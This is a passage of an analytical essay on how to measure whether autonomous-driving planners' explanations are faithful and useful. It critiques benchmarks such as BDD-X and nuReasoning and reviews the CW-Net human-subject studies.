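Mosaic fills part of this gap with a written score for the paths that pass. Time to a possible collision has a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2. A reader can therefore see why one planner's path beat the other's. But the two scores were equal in 52.6% of time steps, and in those steps the system used the learned planner's path by default.

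The few decisions that an override explains are often important. Passengers are more likely to ask about sudden braking than about uneventful driving, and an investigator will want to know whether a rule intervened before a crash. An override is worth having for its safety benefit alone. Its explanations of rejected proposals are also useful, but they are a poor reason to call the learned planner transparent.

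An override can even make the planner's faults harder to notice. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns of this and asks researchers to report what triggers such filters and how often. If the network keeps proposing to drive through red lights and a guard stops the car each time, passengers will see a car that obeys red lights, and the fault will show only in the record of interventions.

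## How to measure a gain in explainability

Developers who add rules to a driving system often report that it has become more explainable. The size of the improvement depends on how explainable the system already was, so a fair test starts by choosing a baseline.

### What to compare with

Suppose a car stops and its new display reads "stopped: pedestrian on the crossing, rule 4". Almost any message would be a big improvement on a blank display. But a modular car already has a scene description in which an engineer can find the pedestrian, so the message adds only that the planner applied rule 4 to that pedestrian. This can still be valuable if the scene description lists thirty objects, but the gain is much smaller than over a blank display.

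A stricter baseline keeps the rule layer but shuffles the names of its concepts, so that "pedestrian", for example, appears as "green light" in every rule and trace. The car drives exactly as before, and the explanations have the same form and length, but nearly all of them are nonsense. A score that stays the same after the shuffle can't depend on what the names mean.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a gain shows |
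|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The driving | Showing something is better than showing nothing |
| The object list of a modular car | Perception and driving | The rules add something to the list |
| The rule layer with shuffled names | Driving, and the form of the rules and traces | The meaning of the names matters |
| The same network, trained without the new method | The network's structure and its data | The method made the difference, not the structure |

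Because Rountree and colleagues included the last comparison, they could tell that the structure of their network accounted for most of its advantage in the racing game.

Systems that write their reasons as text also need to be tested without images as a baseline. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 vision-language models questions about road scenes, then replaced the images with black ones. On open-ended questions, which another language model scored, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score because it could guess plausible answers from the wording. Unbalanced answers also make guessing easier. In DriveLM, the source of the questions, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement, and Xie and colleagues had to rebalance the data. The models they tested are now old, but newer ones are presumably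 better at guessing too.

### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | A perfect score is possible even if |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Decisions the rules settled ÷ all decisions | Every cited fact is false |
| Fact correctness | Traces whose cited facts are all true ÷ traces checked | The facts had no effect on the action |
| Intervention agreement | Changes after which the car did what the rules predict ÷ changes tested | The original facts were false |
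| Stability | Reasons cited in both of two near-identical scenes ÷ reasons cited in at least one, averaged over many pairs | Every trace gives the same wrong reason |
| Length | Facts and rules cited ÷ number of traces | The trace leaves out the decisive fact |

(For length, "perfect" means short.)

**Coverage**, the share of decisions that the rules settle, depends on what counts as settled and what counts as a decision. The rules settle a decision if, applied to the scene description, they leave only the action that the car took. By this definition, Mosaic's safety check settled 0.70% of decisions. Software could print "both paths passed" for all the others, but that would not settle which path to take. A car that makes ten decisions a second and waits at a red light for a minute adds 600 easy decisions to its log, so counting each manoeuvre once is better.

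Measuring **fact correctness** requires a source of truth other than the car, such as people who label the recorded video. The formula above checks only the facts in the trace, so a trace that reads "stopped: red light" passes if the light is red, even if perception missed a pedestrian in front of the car. Testers should also count relevant facts that are missing, as the F1 scores for concepts on BDD-OIA do.

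**Intervention agreement** measures whether the car's action matches the rules' prediction after the scene is changed. Under the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", the car should still stop when the pedestrian is removed but the light is red, so it passes if its action doesn't change.

Testers can change a fact in the scene description or change the scene itself, but when the names are shuffled, only the second test shows that the explanation is wrong. The shuffled rule says "stop if there is a green light". If a tester switches off the value now labelled "green light", the car drives on as the rule predicts, so the nonsense explanation passes. If the tester instead removes a real green light from the camera image, the car doesn't react as the rule predicts.

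*What Do They See?* (2026) erased one object at a time from 210 recorded street scenes and filled in the background realistically, producing 3,062 pairs of images. It then ranked the objects by how far the planned path moved when each one was erased. If the explanation given for a path is a cyclist, but the path moves most when a parked van is erased, the cyclist was probably not the main reason. Paths tend to move slightly after any edit, so testers also need to measure how far they move when an irrelevant object is erased.

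A test of **stability** would have caught the problem in Autoware's crosswalk tutorial, where the display gives two reasons for stopping and then drops one of them, the pedestrian. The moments before and after share one reason out of two, so the score is 0.5. Some changes are legitimate, such as when the car has waited long enough behind a broken-down van to pass it. Testers should therefore choose pairs of moments that fall on the same side of any such limit.

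**Length** is the easiest of the five to measure, but also the easiest to cheat on, because a designer can always shorten an explanation by leaving something out. Comparing lengths is useful only when the explanations do equally well on the other measures. No single length is ideal, since a crash investigator needs far more detail than a passenger.

### A log of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a test drive produced a log of 1,000 decisions (the numbers are invented). The rules settled 800 of them, and the system printed a trace for each. People checked the traces against the recorded video and found all the cited facts true in 640. Engineers then replayed those 640 decisions, each time changing one cited fact that, under the rules, should change the action. The action changed as predicted in 512.

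| Test | Decisions that pass | Share of those tested | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules settled the decision | 800 | 80% | 80% |
| All cited facts were true | 640 | 80% | 64% |
| Changing a cited fact changed the action | 512 | 80% | 51.2% |

The system prints a trace for 80% of decisions, but only 51.2% of all decisions pass the tests of coverage, correctness and agreement. Its developers could truthfully advertise 80% on each test, and many readers would assume that about 80% of decisions have a good explanation.

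They could even report a higher figure for correctness by counting individual facts. If each trace cites five facts and each faulty trace contains just one false fact, 3,840 of the 4,000 cited facts are true, or 96%.

The 488 decisions that fail need different repairs. In 200, the rules didn't determine the action, so they need extending or the learned planner needs its own explanation. In 160, the trace contains a false fact, which is a perception problem. In the other 128, the facts were true, but the one that the engineers changed didn't affect the action as it should have under the rules. These are the hardest to notice without an experiment, because a reader who checks the trace against the video finds nothing wrong.

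The engineers should also replay the 160 decisions with false facts. Suppose the action changes as predicted in 140 of them. Those traces are faithful despite their false facts, like "stopped for a van" in the steam example, and they bring the total that pass the intervention test to 652 of 800. A passenger might care more about the 512 passing traces with true facts, and an engineer about all 652.

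### Why resemblance to human explanations is a poor test

Researchers have often skipped such experiments and instead compared a car's explanations with sentences that people wrote. The best-known collection of these sentences, BDD-X, comes from *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) and is based on 6,984 videos of people driving. Online workers watched each video, imagined that they were driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver did and why, for example "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". According to *X-Blocks* (2026), numerous studies have adopted BDD-X as a benchmark.

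The usual scores measure text overlap. BLEU counts short runs of words that the generated sentence shares with the human one, and CIDEr does the same but gives more weight to unusual wording. If the human wrote "because the light is red", the sentence "because the light is green" shares four of its five words but gets the decisive fact wrong. "The signal has not changed yet" could be correct, but it shares only the word "the".

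A better score could recognise synonyms, but it still couldn't tell whether an explanation is faithful if it only compared the car's sentence with the human one, because it would use no information about what happened inside the car. For example, two cars might watch the same video and both stop, one because of the red light and the other because of the brake lights of the car ahead. If both print "because the light is red", any such score must give them the same result, though only the first car's explanation is faithful.

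Kim and colleagues call the human sentences "post-hoc rationalizations" because observers wrote them. The sentences don't describe the machine's reasons, or even the driver's. Kim and colleagues also say that a true record of what a network was "thinking" is currently impossible to obtain.

Their check of the data suggests how well a typical reason can score. They compared the reasons two workers gave in 165 clips where both had described the action identically, and the CIDEr score was 200.72. When they instead used a reason from a different video with the same action, the score was still 136.72, about two-thirds as high. People stop for a handful of common reasons, so a system that knows only the action can often produce wording that fits.

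*ADAPT* (2023) raised the CIDEr score for reasons on BDD-X from 69.5 to 102.6. This is good evidence that its sentences are more like those the human annotators wrote, but very little evidence about whether they faithfully describe how the system makes its decisions.

Asking people to rate the sentences doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues compared three versions of their system on 250 clips, with three judges each. Judges accepted 62.4% of the reasons when the explanation used exactly the image regions that the driving network had attended to, 66.0% when training pushed the explanation and the driving network towards the same regions, and 64.0% when the two were not linked. These differences amount to a few clips, so the ratings hardly distinguish an explanation tied to the driving network from one that isn't.

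### How newer benchmarks score explanations

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the text-overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr as common ways to score driving commands written in ordinary language. Many researchers now prefer to use a language model as a judge. *LingoQA* (2023) presents a trained judge whose scores matched human ratings better than those of BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr or GPT-4. Such a judge handles synonyms well, but it still measures whether an answer agrees with one that a person would accept.

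In September 2026, the driverless-car company Motional released nuReasoning, a dataset of 20,000 clips of unusual situations, such as roadworks at night or animals on the road. Its announcement promises that researchers will be able to understand "why specific actions were taken" (Motional, 2026). In one clip, a car stops in a construction zone, apparently because it can't handle the roadworks. According to the annotation, it stopped for a small animal further ahead.

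The dataset paper, *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reasons from camera images, map data, the car's motion and the path the car went on to take. Experts reviewed the results and agreed with 84.69% of the decision annotations before correction. Huang and colleagues call the reasons "future-grounded explanations" and do not claim to have recovered what the driver intended. They also warn of hindsight. An annotator who knows that the car stopped will look for a reason to stop and will usually find one.

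The scoring is a clear improvement on BDD-X. Most questions have a definite answer that software checks directly, such as a multiple-choice option, a distance or a position. Text overlap is only a secondary measure, used for free-form explanations. After training on the dataset, Qwen3.5-9B answered 74.4% of the multiple-choice questions about driving decisions correctly, up from 44.9%. Its accuracy on questions about alternative actions rose from 47.2% to 83.4%.

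Those "counterfactual" questions ask whether a different action would have been safe, suboptimal or unsafe. The answers are judgments by Gemini and the reviewers, since nobody carried out the alternative actions. More importantly, the questions are about different actions in the same scene. nuReasoning doesn't include an intervention test, which would check what the car would have done in a different scene.

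It scores driving separately, by comparing a planned five-second path with the recorded one and checking it for collisions, road boundaries, progress and comfort. Training on all the reasoning annotations raised this score from 64.98 to 73.09, which is strong evidence that they help a network learn to drive. But the network generated no reasons while planning these paths, so there was no explanation to test. Another version that generated reasons before planning took about 1.7 seconds per scene instead of 0.2 and scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of a comparable network that generated none.

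Motional has also announced a competition that evaluates planning and reasoning jointly on 1,000 private scenes. A model could still earn points for a good path and a good answer even if the two were unconnected.

Some benchmarks compare a model's written reason with its planned path. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, extract the speed and steering actions from the reason and check whether the path contains them. Across ten models, all the actions matched in only 3% to 50% of scenes. Their method also handles rewording well, scoring 0.95 out of 1 in a test with synonyms in three languages, compared with 0.66 for BLEU.

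For eight of the ten models, following the actions described in the text produced better driving than following the model's own path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that written reasons are more trustworthy for audits than people usually assume. That seems too generous, because a sensible plan that the car didn't follow doesn't explain what the car did, though it may be useful to a designer.

A match between the stated reason and the planned path can also be misleading, since both may follow separately from the images. Wagner and colleagues therefore also removed the reasoning from four models, and planning got slightly better in three and slightly worse in one. Consistency checks can even reward evasive answers. *Cross-Stage Coherence in Hierarchical Driving VQA* (2026) acknowledges that its check can rate a plan that lists both "brake to a stop" and "keep going at the same speed" above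 a decisive plan that leaves out a safety keyword.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses three scores at once as training rewards. The first is a language model's grade of the written reason against a reference, the second measures whether the reason is consistent with the action, and the third measures the quality of the path. Scoring these separately is sensible, but none of the scores tests whether changing the reason changes the path.

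### A test plan

A good test of a hybrid system could go as follows.

1. **Fix the baselines and the decisions in advance.** Otherwise developers can choose the comparison that flatters the system. The baselines should include the object list and the shuffled names.
2. **Report rare scenes separately.** If 20 of 1,000 decisions involve someone stepping into the road and every one of those explanations fails, the total falls by only two percentage points. By Wagner and colleagues' estimate, driving straight and ordinary turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, and almost any reason fits them. Their own collection of 1,000 scenes, with accidents, road closures and bad weather, took two years to record.
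3. **Test in an unfamiliar place.** *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trained its planner on US roads, then measured both path accuracy and faithfulness on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.
4. **Check the facts, then change them.** Testers should change both the scene description and the images, and include edits that shouldn't matter. For written reasons, they should also try meaningless filler of the same length, as Manalu and colleagues did.
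5. **Change the rules.** The new rules should require different actions in scenes where the old ones allowed the network to confuse two concepts.
6. **Measure the driving with and without the explanations.** When Kim and colleagues made their network concentrate on fewer parts of the image, the CIDEr score of its reasons rose from 64.2 to 69.5, but its average error in predicting acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s². The car also has to drive in a simulator that reacts to it, not just match recorded paths.

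Whether people can predict the car better is a further question, which requires human participants.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide an example for the fifth step. They trained five systems on artificial road scenes with ordinary traffic rules, then scored the systems' actions under the rules for an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

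| System | Actions, ordinary rules | Actions, ambulance rules | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Logic tensor networks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Network using CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

All five got worse, and the ordinary network, which had been the best, lost half its score. But the results don't follow the concept scores. The concept bottleneck had the best concepts and the worst actions under the new rules, partly because its final stage was too simple for the task. The CLIP network had the lowest concept score and coped best with the change. Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract the last two networks' concepts afterwards, which adds noise, so those two concept scores may be too low. Even so, the systems rank differently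 depending on which of these columns is used.

A system can likewise drive well but explain its driving inaccurately. In Wagner and colleagues' test, Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of all ten models, but its paths fully matched its stated actions in only 14% of scenes.

Combining the measures into one number would hide such differences. Suppose two cars each have explanations that pass all three tests for 512 of 1,000 decisions. The first car's rules settle only those 512 decisions, and it prints nothing for the rest. The second prints a trace for all 1,000, and every cited fact is true, but in 488 cases changing the fact doesn't change the decision. Both score 51.2%, even though the second car gives its passengers convincing but wrong explanations almost half the time. If a developer publishes all the counts, from 1,000 decisions down to 512, readers can tell which kind of car it is.

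## Whether explanations help people predict the car

A person who supervises a self-driving car needs a good mental model, meaning accurate beliefs about why the car acts as it does and what it will do next. An explanation can pass every test on recorded driving data and still not give anyone this model. Researchers can only find out whether it does by showing it to people and asking them to predict what the car will do.

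*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explanations help people predict the car more thoroughly than most studies do. The team, from MIT and Motional, installed CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) in a real car, watched how safety drivers reacted to its explanations, and then ran online experiments with larger groups. Rountree and colleagues compared their own CCW-Net with this design.

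### Named concepts inside a learned planner

The planner that Kenny and colleagues started with receives a finished scene description, including the other road users, the map and the route. It considers 146 candidate paths. A simple generator supplies 143 smooth paths to points along the route, and a network that predicts how traffic will move adds three more. Another network turns each path, together with the scene, into a list of numbers. A final layer converts that list into a reward, which is higher for paths that more closely resemble what a human driver would do. The car takes the path with the highest reward. The planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving.

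CW-Net replaces the original planner's final layer with two small networks. The first, a concept classifier, gives each path a score for every concept on a list of eight or ten, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to cyclist" or "slow". The second computes the path's reward from those scores alone. Training changed only these two networks and gave equal weight to matching the concept labels and choosing the path that the original planner had chosen. A screen in the car shows the concept scores for the chosen path as percentages.

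CW-Net is a concept bottleneck, but it has no written rules. A learned network turns the concepts into a reward, so a driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle: 60%" can't look up how that affects what the car does. The explanation also covers only the steps after perception, so it can't show why perception made a mistake.

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the concept scores are the only input to the final choice. This is true of the scores, but less clearly true of their names. Whether the car is close to a cyclist is the same for all 146 paths, so a "cyclist" score that contained only that fact couldn't favour one path over another. Concepts for direction and speed could at most sort the paths into a few groups. To pick a single path, the second network has to rely on finer differences between the scores, which the names don't describe. This is leakage,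 as in the example of the woman at the kerb.

Rountree and colleagues found that an absent concept affected CW-Net's output about as much as a present one, so the concept with the highest percentage may not matter most in Motional's planner either.

### Good driving, poor concepts

The researchers compared CW-Net with the original planner in nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark based on recorded driving. When following a lane or slowing from high speed, the original planner covered more than 93% of the distance a human driver did and avoided collisions in more than 90% of cases. It did worse when starting from a standstill, covering 74% of the distance and avoiding collisions in 81% of cases. CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original's on every measure. This is good evidence that adding a concept layer to a planner doesn't have to make it drive worse.

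CW-Net was much less successful at recognising its concepts in scenes that it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Average over the concepts | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | Share of all "present" and "absent" answers that were right |
| Precision | 23% | Share of "present" answers that were right |
| Recall | 77% | Share of the concepts actually present that CW-Net reported |
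| F1 score | 0.31 | Precision and recall combined, with 1 as a perfect score |

If a concept with exactly this precision and recall were present in 100 scenes, CW-Net would report it in 77 of them and in about 258 scenes where it is absent. An accuracy of 54% is also low. For a concept present in a tenth of all scenes, a program that always answered "absent" would be right 90% of the time.

CW-Net's accuracy varied widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. It recognised "slow" well, with an F1 score of 0.82, but its score for "close to cyclist" was near zero. The preprint of the same title by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) lists precision for the concepts that matter most here. It was 0.20 for "approaching stopped vehicle", 0.10 for "close to another vehicle", 0.03 for "close to pedestrian" and 0.00 for "close to cyclist". These figures don't support the claim in MIT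 News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the large training set enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in many settings.

The second network matched the original planner closely even though most of the "present" answers were wrong. It could hardly have done so if it had received only the named facts. The scores probably contain much of the information that the original planner used, under names that describe it only loosely.

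### Three surprises on the test track

The team then put CW-Net in a car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and a researcher and an engineer on board. The researchers set only a rough plan for each day and waited for the car to do something odd. They recorded why the drivers thought it had happened, both before and after the drivers considered the concept scores.

The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually steered the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell, and the car drove on.

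This sensible experiment counts against the driver's first idea. But Kenny and colleagues used a different version of CW-Net here. Its concept classifier was a parallel head and the original final layer still chose the path, so the displayed concept can't have caused the stop. More likely, being near the parked cars led to both the stop and the high score. The displayed concept was a good hint for the driver, but this case is not evidence for the bottleneck design.

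Elsewhere on the track, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The screen showed that the score for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although the road ahead was empty. The car still stopped there after the team removed the cone. The concept score and speed curves were nearly the same as before, differing by 7.37 and 1.6 respectively, while the curves for random events differed by more than 200 on average.

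Removing the cone showed that it wasn't the cause, but not that "approaching stopped vehicle" was, because the score stayed high in both runs. Other evidence supports that conclusion, including the design of this version and the car's tendency to slow down across the tests whenever the score rose above 0.5. A direct test would have forced the score down and checked whether the planner chose a different path. An engineer would also need to know why CW-Net finds a scene similar to training scenes with a stopped vehicle. The preprint acknowledges that CW-Net can report the similarity but not the reason for it.

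In the last case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver noticed this over time and became more careful, switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate backup system, which brakes when a collision is imminent, had stopped the car every time.

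This is the most impressive of the three. Anyone who only watched the car would have concluded that it handled cyclists well. The concept score correctly led the driver to trust the planner less, but it didn't explain the stop. Motional claims in its own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but no concept triggered this stop.

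Because nobody staged these events, they are more realistic than most laboratory tests. But they are three notable cases from a longer series of drives, and these successes can't establish how often the same screen would mislead a driver. The choice of planner probably also helped the explanations succeed. Tomov explains that the team used an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". A better planner would surprise its driver less often, so there would be less for the explanations to correct.

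### Can a badly recognised concept be useful?

Kenny and colleagues argue that concepts with low accuracy are often particularly useful, because CW-Net's failure to recognise a concept may be the reason the car acts wrongly. The cyclist concept is their best example, since its score stayed near zero and the planner was blind to cyclists.

A low score is hard to interpret because it can have more than one cause. The planner may lack the information, or it may have the information but the concept classifier fails to find it. In the second case, the driver would worry about a danger that doesn't exist. The preprint gives several reasons for the low cyclist score: missing inputs, too few training scenes with cyclists, and a training penalty that didn't work well. An engineer would have to fix each of these differently, but the score on the screen doesn't show which one caused it, and it took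 a separate analysis to find the missing inputs.

False alarms can still help a driver predict what the car will do. Suppose 97 out of 100 reports of a nearby pedestrian are wrong. The reports are almost worthless as information about the road, but if the car brakes for pedestrians who aren't there, they could help the driver predict the braking. "Approaching stopped vehicle" seems to be this kind of concept. Four out of five reports were wrong in the validation data, but on the track a score above 0.5 was a good sign that the car was about to slow down.

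The argument holds for a poorly recognised concept if its score predicts what the planner does, which researchers can check for each concept. It is more convincing for engineers, who can follow up a strange score with an experiment, than for drivers in traffic. A score that always stays near zero also has little value as a live display, because the driver could learn from a sentence in the manual that the planner ignores cyclists.

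### Showing the surprises to other people

The researchers turned the three track events into an online survey to find out whether other people would learn the same things. Nine drivers and engineers from Motional and 30 people recruited through the survey site Prolific took part.

Participants watched a video of each event and rated two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, such as the cone and a wrongly detected vehicle. They also predicted what the car would do if something were different, said how confident they were, and explained their prediction in their own words. Then they watched the same video with the concept scores added and answered the questions again.

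Beliefs improved for 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others. People whose beliefs improved also tended to make better predictions, and this link was statistically significant in both groups. The link matters because a person could learn to repeat the right reason without being able to use it to predict what the car will do.

The counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants had only two reasons to choose from, and a screen that reads "approaching stopped vehicle" nearly gives away the answer. "Improved" also covers people who kept the wrong reason but became less confident in it. No group watched the video twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from a second viewing or from being asked the same question again.

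The written answers are better evidence, since nobody had to pick from a list. GPT-5, a language model, judged whether each person's first or second answer was closer to the true reason. The researchers adjusted GPT-5's instructions using the experts' answers, then applied them once to the non-experts' answers. The non-experts' second answers were clearly closer to the true reason than their first. Among the experts, the link between better answers and better predictions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), which isn't surprising with nine people.

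### Stopping the video to ask questions

The largest experiment measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, using the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In SAGAT, researchers interrupt a task without warning and ask questions about three levels of awareness: the participant's own perception (what is there?), comprehension (what does it mean?) and projection (what will happen next?).

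The researchers drove a car with CW-Net around Las Vegas and recorded what it displayed. They selected six surprising events, such as an unnecessary stop, and six similar but unsurprising ones. Participants watched videos of all twelve, plus one to check that they were paying attention. After each video, the screen went black and they answered six yes-or-no questions: four on perception, one on comprehension and one on projection.

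Of 100 participants, 99 passed the attention checks. In their videos, 51 of them saw CW-Net's concepts, and the other 48 saw the car's speed and steering. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A positive number means the group with concepts did better.

| Type of question | Surprising events | Unsurprising events |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
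| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three differences were statistically significant for surprising events, and none were for unsurprising events. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.61 means that about 73% of the people who saw concepts predicted the car better than the average person who didn't, and a difference of 1.29 means that about 90% did.

#### What the control group saw

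Showing the control group speed and steering was better than showing nothing, because both groups then had a changing display to watch. But participants could hardly work out from those numbers why the car stopped. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the comparison as one between concept-based explanations and no explanation. A list of detected objects would have been a stricter control.

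The biggest effect, on the perception questions, is the least interesting, because those questions asked what the car was taking into account and one group had the names of such things on the screen. The difference of 1.29 shows that people can read the display and remember it for a few seconds. The benefit for projection, the level that matters most to a safety driver, was about half as large, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 1.01.

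#### Where the events came from

The researchers picked the surprising events from about five hours of recordings because they resembled the events on the test track, where the explanations had already proved helpful. The experiment therefore shows that the benefit carries over to new people and similar scenes, but it can't show how often the concepts explain surprising events. Two events per concept is also a very small sample of what happens on the road. The new recordings contained no cyclists, so the researchers used pedestrians instead.

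A more serious limitation is that CW-Net didn't drive the car in Las Vegas. The planner was too experimental for public roads, so a person drove while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers then looked for moments when the driver happened to behave as the planner had on the track. Participants therefore answered "Why is the AV doing that?" about a car that had stopped because a person pressed the brake. The recordings also can't show what the planner would have done next.

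Kenny and colleagues argue that the public roads make the study more realistic than work in simulators. The streets and traffic were more realistic, but a simulator would have reproduced the car's behaviour more faithfully. The strongest evidence that explanations help people predict this planner comes from the track, where the planner was in control.

They also report that the concept scores had much the same distribution in Las Vegas as on the track more than a year earlier, with a different car and software, and they take this as a sign that CW-Net is robust. The similarity shows that the output is stable, but it is little evidence of accuracy, because a good pedestrian detector should give more high scores in places with more pedestrians.

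#### Ordinary driving

In unsurprising events, people who saw the concepts did worse on comprehension by 0.51 standard deviations, a difference almost as large as the gain in projection for surprising events. This result deserves more attention than it gets, because with groups of 51 and 48, a difference of that size has a p-value of about 0.01 by itself. It stopped being significant only after the researchers corrected for running several tests.

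The correction is good practice, and the difference may well be due to chance. But the paper goes too far in concluding that explanations helped in unusual situations "without adversely affecting situational awareness during routine operations". The best estimate is that they did some harm in routine driving, and the plausible range runs from a very small loss to a large one. One possible cause is that, if most "present" answers are wrong, the screen will often show a false concept while the car is driving normally, and some people will believe it.

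Most driving is unsurprising, so an always-on display would mostly run in the conditions where it didn't help. A display could instead show explanations only when the car does something unexpected, but the software would then have to recognise what people find unexpected. It would also have shown no explanation in the cyclist case, because that stop looked normal.

### The same policy as a tree, a text or a program

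CW-Net's experiments compared giving people an explanation with giving them none. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared different formats of the same explanation. Their simulated car drove on a three-lane highway and followed a decision tree that reached each decision in at most three yes-or-no questions. The explanation was the complete set of rules that the car followed, so it was certain to be faithful.

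The 231 participants first watched the car drive for a minute. Then they saw four short clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up". Each participant then read one of four versions of the explanation: a drawing of the tree, a text generated from it, a simplified text with clearer wording and layout, or a program made of if-else statements. Afterward, they did the same task again.

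The main score weighted each answer by the person's confidence, which ranged from 0.2 to 1. A correct answer scored the confidence value, and a wrong answer scored its negative. Someone who answered wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with 0.8 went from −0.6 to 0.8 on that clip, a gain of 1.4 points.

| | Best for predicting the car | Rated best by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The tree, with about 1.3 more correct answers out of 4 than the simplified text | The simplified text, rated more useful than the tree or the program |
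| Trust | No significant difference between formats | No significant difference between formats |

People preferred the simplified text, even though it helped them less in predicting what the car would do. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers which they found most useful would therefore have picked the less effective format.

The tree and the program had a smaller advantage over the simplified text among people with little computer science experience, and people with more experience liked the program more. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Another wrote that it made them doubt an answer without giving them a better one. A single format is therefore unlikely to suit both test engineers and passengers.

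The tree helped participants in this study, while decision trees didn't help significantly in Siu and colleagues' experiment on formal rules. The tasks may explain the difference. Siu's participants had to judge a whole set of rules, while participants here only had to follow one branch of a small tree for each scene. A real planner would need a far larger tree.

Half of the participants saw the car crash at the end of the first video, and the other half saw it reach a finish line. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the system but predicted its behaviour as well as those who saw it finish.

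### Better prediction is not the same as more trust

Suppose a driver supervises 100 manoeuvres, and 10 of them will end in a crash unless the driver takes over (the numbers are invented).

| Display | Takeovers in the 10 dangerous cases | Takeovers in the 90 safe cases | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Explanations that improve prediction | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Explanations that only increase trust | 2 | 1 | 8 |

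Both kinds of explanation reduce takeovers, and the driver might call both reassuring in a survey. With the second kind, the driver takes over least often and would probably report the most trust, but has the most crashes. Trust is useful only if the driver trusts the car more when it can handle the situation than when it can't.

None of the CW-Net results measure appropriate trust. Kenny and colleagues tested beliefs, predictions and situation awareness, and they mention appropriate trust as something such systems could build. MIT News likewise presents it as a longer-term hope. The cyclist case, where the driver rightly relied on the car less, comes closest to a measurement. Tambwekar and Gombolay asked about trust and found no significant effect of the explanation's format, although they suspect that people watching a simple animation didn't feel much was at stake.

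#### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can be wrong about the road or about the planner. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was wrong about the road, which was empty beside the cone, but apparently right about the planner. Showing this kind of explanation is safer when the driver can see well. On a clear day, a driver can see that the road is empty and conclude that the planner is mistaken. At night or in fog, the same message could convince the driver that the car has detected something real.

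The problem is worse if the displayed concept had nothing to do with the action. The preprint included a fourth event, not among the published paper's three cases, in which the car braked, but not because of the concept on the screen. People who saw the explanation still gave significantly different answers from those who saw a generic message. One event can't establish how easily wrong explanations mislead people, but it suggests that an explanation can change people's beliefs whether or not it is right.

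In the replays of the three track events, the concepts always pointed towards the true reason, so people would have improved whether they thought carefully about the display or simply believed it. Only an experiment that includes wrong explanations can tell these two groups apart. The difference matters because people who simply believe the display will be in danger when it fails.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which people without medical training deferred to an AI system even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. The study concerned wrong advice rather than wrong explanations, and a diagnosis allows more time than a braking car does. The result is still a reason to doubt that passengers would treat a false message as critically as a safety driver would. In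 the CW-Net replays, experts and non-experts changed their beliefs to a similar degree, but the replays gave the experts no false explanation to catch.

#### Time and attention

A driver also has to read the explanation while watching the road. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the project's website says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them.

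The percentages are easy to misread because the threshold for counting a concept as active varies. When the researchers prepared the Las Vegas videos, they used thresholds based on the track data, which were 50% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 94% for "close to another vehicle". A driver who saw 85% for "close to another vehicle" would probably think it was clearly active, although it was below the threshold. Showing only the names of the active concepts would be quicker to read and would fit Miller's finding that people want one or two causes, not probabilities.

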